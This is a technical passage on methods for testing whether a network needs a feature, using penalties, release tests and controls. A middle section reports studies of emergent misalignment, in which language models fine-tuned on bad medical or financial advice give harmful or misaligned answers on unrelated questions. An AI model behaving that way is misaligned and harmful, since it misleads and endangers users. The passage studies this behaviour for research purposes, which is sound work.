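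Attribution patching tends to miss saturated attention heads, and a penalty can also fail to change them. The gradient of a penalty on an attention weight α with respect to the underlying score contains the factor α(1 − α), which is 0.25 at α = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at α = 0.999. A saturated head may therefore keep its pattern if researchers add the penalty late. Starting the penalty before the head saturates would avoid this.

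Training length matters for a similar reason. Loshchilov and Hutter found that the best weight decay gets smaller as the number of updates grows. A feature that survives 10,000 steps at a given λ might disappear by 100,000, so a report that it survived should give the training length as well as λ.

### Conflicting gradients and unstable games

At any smooth minimum of the total loss, the task gradient and the penalty gradient cancel exactly, so conflict between them is not in itself a sign of bad optimisation. This conflict is the trade-off that the experiment is meant to measure. It becomes a problem when training stalls before the gradients cancel. Researchers can check for this by computing both gradients on a large sample at the end of training. If each gradient has length 1, a sum of length 0.05 means that training is close to a resting point, while a sum of length 0.9 means that it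 is not.

*Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) removes conflict by subtracting the parts of the secondary loss's gradient that lie along the main task's current gradient and its running average, then limiting the size of what is left. The secondary update then leaves the main loss on that batch unchanged to first order. Qiao and colleagues similarly limit how far their correction may oppose the task gradient. They prove that when they allow no opposition, the next step's task loss is no higher than with plain Adam, provided the loss is smooth and the step is small enough.

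A penalty restricted in this way can show that the network does not need the feature, if the feature disappears and the task loss stays low. But if the feature survives, that does not show the network needs it, because the restriction may have kept training from reaching a network without it.

Training against a probe adds another difficulty, because the probe changes whenever the network does. In the simplest example, the network contributes a number $x$ and the probe a number $y$. Training changes $x$ to lower the product $xy$ and changes $y$ to raise it, so the balance point is $x = y = 0$. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, they become $x - \eta y$ and $y + \eta x$, and

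$$(x - \eta y)^2 + (y + \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

Every step takes them further from the balance point, and at η = 0.1 the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Real networks are more complicated and often settle, but if they don't, the measured cost depends on when training stopped. Testing several late checkpoints, each with a newly trained probe, would show whether this is happening. If task loss and probe accuracy vary widely between checkpoints, no single checkpoint gives a reliable cost.

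### A general solution that the task does not need

Training can strongly favour a feature that the task doesn't need. One example is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one subject makes it give harmful or stereotypically evil answers on unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

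They first tried to keep the change narrow by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Diluting it further, to 1:12, eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model then hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

They succeeded by adding a penalty on changes in behaviour outside medicine:

$$L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}_{\text{other}}.$$

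The KL term measures how much the fine-tuned model's output probabilities differ from those of the original chat model on questions about other subjects.

| Fine-tuning | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

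The model could therefore give bad medical advice at least as often without becoming generally misaligned. To learn why ordinary training produces the general solution instead, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions using small additions to one of the model's 48 layers. They used a *steering vector*, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations, and *LoRA adapters* of rank 1 and rank 32, which are small trainable matrices that modify the layer's existing weights.

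They scaled each trained addition up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its best loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's. They also mixed random noise into each addition, replacing its parameters $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\;x + \epsilon\, y,$$

where $y$ is noise at right angles to $x$. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as the noise increased. Finally, they removed the KL penalty and continued training, and the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

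The narrow model gave bad medical advice as often as the general model but had a higher loss. This may be because a narrow model has to recognise which questions are medical, and even rare failures to do so can raise the average loss a lot. Suppose a general model always gives the next word of the training answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. A narrow model gives it 0.85 in 95% of cases, but only 0.01 in the 5% where it fails to recognise a medical question. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.81, but its average loss is 0.38.

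Whether general misalignment is "needed" thus depends on the measure of performance. A model can give bad medical advice without it, but may need it to reach the lowest training loss with these small additions. A larger addition might narrow the gap in loss by detecting medical questions more reliably.

The KL penalty acts on the model's outputs, so the experiment doesn't identify an internal feature that ordinary training favours. At low strengths, the penalty didn't remove the tendency it targeted. Some models gave no misaligned answers when tested normally but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. At higher strengths, scaling up no longer had this effect, and they used these solutions in their comparison.

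*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust and general the phenomenon is. The researchers reproduced emergent misalignment while training a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, renewed training on risky advice did misalign the model. How easily a model switches between solutions can therefore depend on superficial properties of the data, which is a reason to repeat Soligo and colleagues' reversion test with other datasets.

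Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the general solution is less general than its name suggests. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models' answers were more evil when the prompt's activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data (average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness). Rewriting advice data as code, or code data as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different datasets shared one direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found similar directions for datasets with similar formats, but in one model the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (cosine similarity −0.04).

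A different result supports the claim that training tends towards the broad solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset. No run combined clearly better general behaviour with a similar or lower training loss. The tendency is therefore unlikely to be specific to one schedule, though it could still depend on the optimiser or the form of fine-tuning.

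### The release test

Soligo and colleagues finished with a *release test*, in which they removed the penalty and continued training to see whether the feature returned. The result is most informative when researchers also track the loss.

| After the penalty ends | Task loss recovers | Task loss stays high |
|---|---|---|
| The feature returns | The network may need the feature, or training may merely favour it | The penalty did other damage that training has not repaired |
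| The feature stays away | The feature is replaceable | The network may need the feature but be unable to relearn it, or the penalty did other damage |

The outcome is clearest when the network, once released from the penalty, does the task as well as the baseline without the feature. This directly shows that another solution exists, unless the feature's function has merely moved elsewhere in the network. The earlier rise in loss must then have come from the penalty's interference with training.

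A returning feature is much weaker evidence, because training may favour a feature that the network doesn't need, as with the induction heads that Şahin and colleagues reset. In the misalignment experiment, the narrow model's behaviour before the release shows that it could do without general misalignment. If most of the loss recovers before a feature returns, most of the recovery can't depend on that feature.

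If neither the feature nor the loss recovers, the network may have missed a critical window, as Chen and colleagues suggest for grammatical attention. Training a new network without the penalty would only repeat the baseline. A more useful way to test whether the feature is needed is to produce a network that lacks the feature by another route, such as training normally and adding the penalty late.

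The optimiser can distort the release test too. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's average of squared gradients still gives the old values about 37% of their original weight 1,000 steps after the penalty ends. If the penalty's gradients were large, Adam will keep making unusually small updates to the affected weights for a while. Resetting the averages removes this effect but can also disturb training, so the baseline needs the same reset. Many schedules also reduce the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training, and a feature can hardly return if the weights barely change.

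### Silent neurons and lost dimensions

A penalty can also make a network effectively smaller. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a penalty pushes a neuron's input below zero for every example, the neuron contributes nothing and receives no gradient from the task, so ordinary training may not make it active again. This can reduce a penalty on large activations even if the network hasn't learned a substitute for the feature.

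The usual way to find such neurons is to compare each neuron's average activity with that of its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\bar h_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \bar h_k},$$

where $\bar h_i$ is neuron $i$'s average absolute activation and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Researchers often call a neuron *dormant* if $s_i$ is at most 0.01. In a layer with an average activity of 2, a neuron that averages 0.01 has a score of 0.005 and counts as dormant.

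Because the score is relative, it can miss a uniform fall in activity across the layer. It also misses ReLU neurons that are always on, which add no nonlinearity because they just pass on a weighted sum of their inputs. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) therefore measure the *firing rate*, the share of inputs for which a neuron is active. The on-off state of a neuron that fires half the time carries one bit of information about the input, compared with 0.08 bits for a neuron that fires 99% of the time.

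Robine and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Resetting dormant neurons, an established remedy, removed most of the silent ones. But it left many neurons firing on 75% to 95% of inputs, and it gave lower accuracy than the other remedies they tested.

A layer can also lose capacity while all its neurons stay active, if they come to carry the same information. *Effective rank* estimates how many independent directions the activations use. One common definition divides the singular values of the activation matrix by their sum to give shares $p_i$, and computes

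$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, even though the ordinary rank is still 4.

A lower effective rank isn't necessarily harmful. Removing a feature can remove a dimension that the task never needed, and a good solution to a simple task may use few dimensions. In Robine and colleagues' two-class tasks, networks with two standard stabilising techniques ended with effective ranks of 257 to 333 and were more accurate than the ordinary network, which ended with 92. But in another experiment, where the number of classes grew over time, effective rank didn't reliably distinguish better methods from worse ones.

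### Has the network lost its ability to learn?

A network may do its current task well but be slow to learn anything new. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*, and they study it mainly in networks trained for a long time on changing data. If a penalty causes loss of plasticity, the network will be slow to learn a substitute for the missing feature, and the measured cost will be too high. The studies below didn't penalise features, but the same measurements would work equally well on penalised networks.

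Rosseau and colleagues define plasticity as the share of the avoidable loss that training removes within a fixed budget, averaged over possible tasks. If a network starts a task 2.0 above the lowest loss it could reach and ends 0.5 above it, training has removed 75% of the avoidable loss on that task. The lowest reachable loss is usually unknown, so researchers tend to compare how quickly different networks learn the same new task.

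Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, did this with language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages, and measured the area under its loss curve. A larger area means slower learning. They reset the optimiser at the start of each language, so stale averages in Adam can't explain the results.

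All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, while the larger ones first improved for several cycles. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the number of language blocks before the decline starts is proportional to the model's size raised to the power 0.83, so doubling the size multiplies that number by about 1.8. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task aren't the only cause.

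None of their internal measurements reliably predicted the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the neurons in the eighth layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more of its ability to learn, although its share of dormant neurons did not increase after the fifth cycle. They also counted *lazy* attention heads, which spread their attention almost evenly, and *collapsed* heads, which concentrate it on very few words. These counts rose in some models and fell in others.

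Weight size is an equally unreliable sign. Researchers often associate growing weights with lost plasticity, but in Robine and colleagues' experiment with a growing number of classes, the networks with the most dormant neurons had the smallest weights. This was probably because weight decay kept shrinking the weights of neurons that no longer received a task gradient. *FIRE* (2026) points to another possible sign, a more sharply curved loss on new data, which makes training unstable.

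Researchers should therefore test the penalised network's ability to learn directly, by training copies of it, the baseline and a freshly initialised network on the same new task, with the penalty off and the same settings. The new task shouldn't depend on the penalised feature; otherwise, the penalised network might learn slowly because it lacks the feature. If it learns much more slowly than the baseline, lost plasticity may explain some of its drop in performance on the original task.

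### Controls for a penalty experiment

Each control below tests one alternative explanation. The networks being compared must retain similar amounts of the feature, because removing more of it can in itself harm performance more.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that supports a need for the feature | Result that supports the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any penalty this strong hurts training | Sham penalty | The real penalty costs clearly more | Both cost about the same |
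| λ is higher than it needs to be | Sweep of λ | Cost depends on how much of the feature remains | Cost keeps rising after the feature has gone |
| Training was too short | Train both networks longer | The gap remains after both losses level off | The gap closes |
| The network became too small | Wider networks | The cost stays about the same | The cost shrinks with width |
| The starting point was bad | Penalise new and already trained networks | Both are costly | One of them is cheap |
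| The penalty disrupted training | Release test | The loss recovers only as the feature returns | The loss recovers without the feature |

Matching the strength of a sham penalty takes some care, because the same λ can mean very different things for two penalties. *TASER* (2026), which compares several penalties meant to make networks smoother, sets each coefficient by

$$\lambda = \rho\,\frac{G_{\text{task}}}{G_P},$$

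where $G_{\text{task}}$ and $G_P$ are the typical sizes of the task and penalty gradients at the start of training, and ρ is the desired ratio between them. Suppose the task gradient is 2, the real penalty's gradient is 0.5 and the sham's is 4. For a ratio of 0.1, the real penalty needs λ = 0.4 and the sham needs λ = 0.05. Since the balance can shift during training and Adam rescales both gradients, matching each penalty's share of the weight updates throughout training would be more accurate.

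Even then, a sham can be too easy to satisfy. For class selectivity, a sham could sort the pictures into random groups and penalise neurons that prefer one group, but an ordinary network has little preference for random groups, so the penalty would have almost nothing to remove. A better sham targets something that is present in a similar amount but irrelevant under the hypothesis, such as attention between unrelated words that are as far apart as the grammatical pairs. Using several shams guards against the chance that one of them suppresses something important.

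Varying the penalty strength λ can reveal unnecessary damage without a sham control. Suppose penalties of strength 1 and 10 both reduce a feature to 0.01, but the task loss is 1.85 with the weaker penalty and 2.05 with the stronger one. The extra 0.20 of loss wasn't needed to reduce the feature to 0.01, because the weaker penalty did so without it.

If the network is trained for longer, the baseline should be trained for just as long, since both may still be improving. In small language models, longer training can also cause the loss of plasticity that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues observed. If a gap persists after very long training, it is worth running the learning test before attributing the gap to the feature.

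Widening the network gives it more room for a substitute. If the cost of a penalty is 0.20 at the original width, 0.11 at twice the width and 0.05 at four times, the feature was probably an efficient use of limited space. The original network may still need the feature, but the task doesn't require larger networks to have it. Costs of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.20 would suggest that lack of space isn't the cause. Width can also make training easier, so a shrinking cost doesn't show whether the wider network overcame a lack of space or a difficulty in optimisation.

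Keeping neurons active during the penalised run would separate these possibilities further. Robine and colleagues do this by adding an offset to each neuron's input, which rises when the neuron fires too rarely and falls when it fires too often. The baseline must have the same offsets, because they also help ordinary networks. On the two-class tasks, holding ReLU neurons near a 50% firing rate raised accuracy by about one point. The method doesn't suit tests of class selectivity, though, because a neuron that fires on half of all pictures can't respond only to one class in ten.

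Penalising the feature in both new and trained networks helps because each approach can fail where the other succeeds. A new network may need the feature to learn, as Gelberg and colleagues found with positional embeddings, while a trained network may be unable to leave its existing solution. If equally little of the feature remains in both, but the cost is 0.25 for the new network and 0.02 for the trained one, the lower figure is the better estimate of what the task requires. This is because the cost in any network without the feature, even an ablated one, is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost. The comparison needs a well-trained baseline. It also needs fresh test data, because picking the best of many runs and measuring its cost on the same data would make the cost look smaller than it is.
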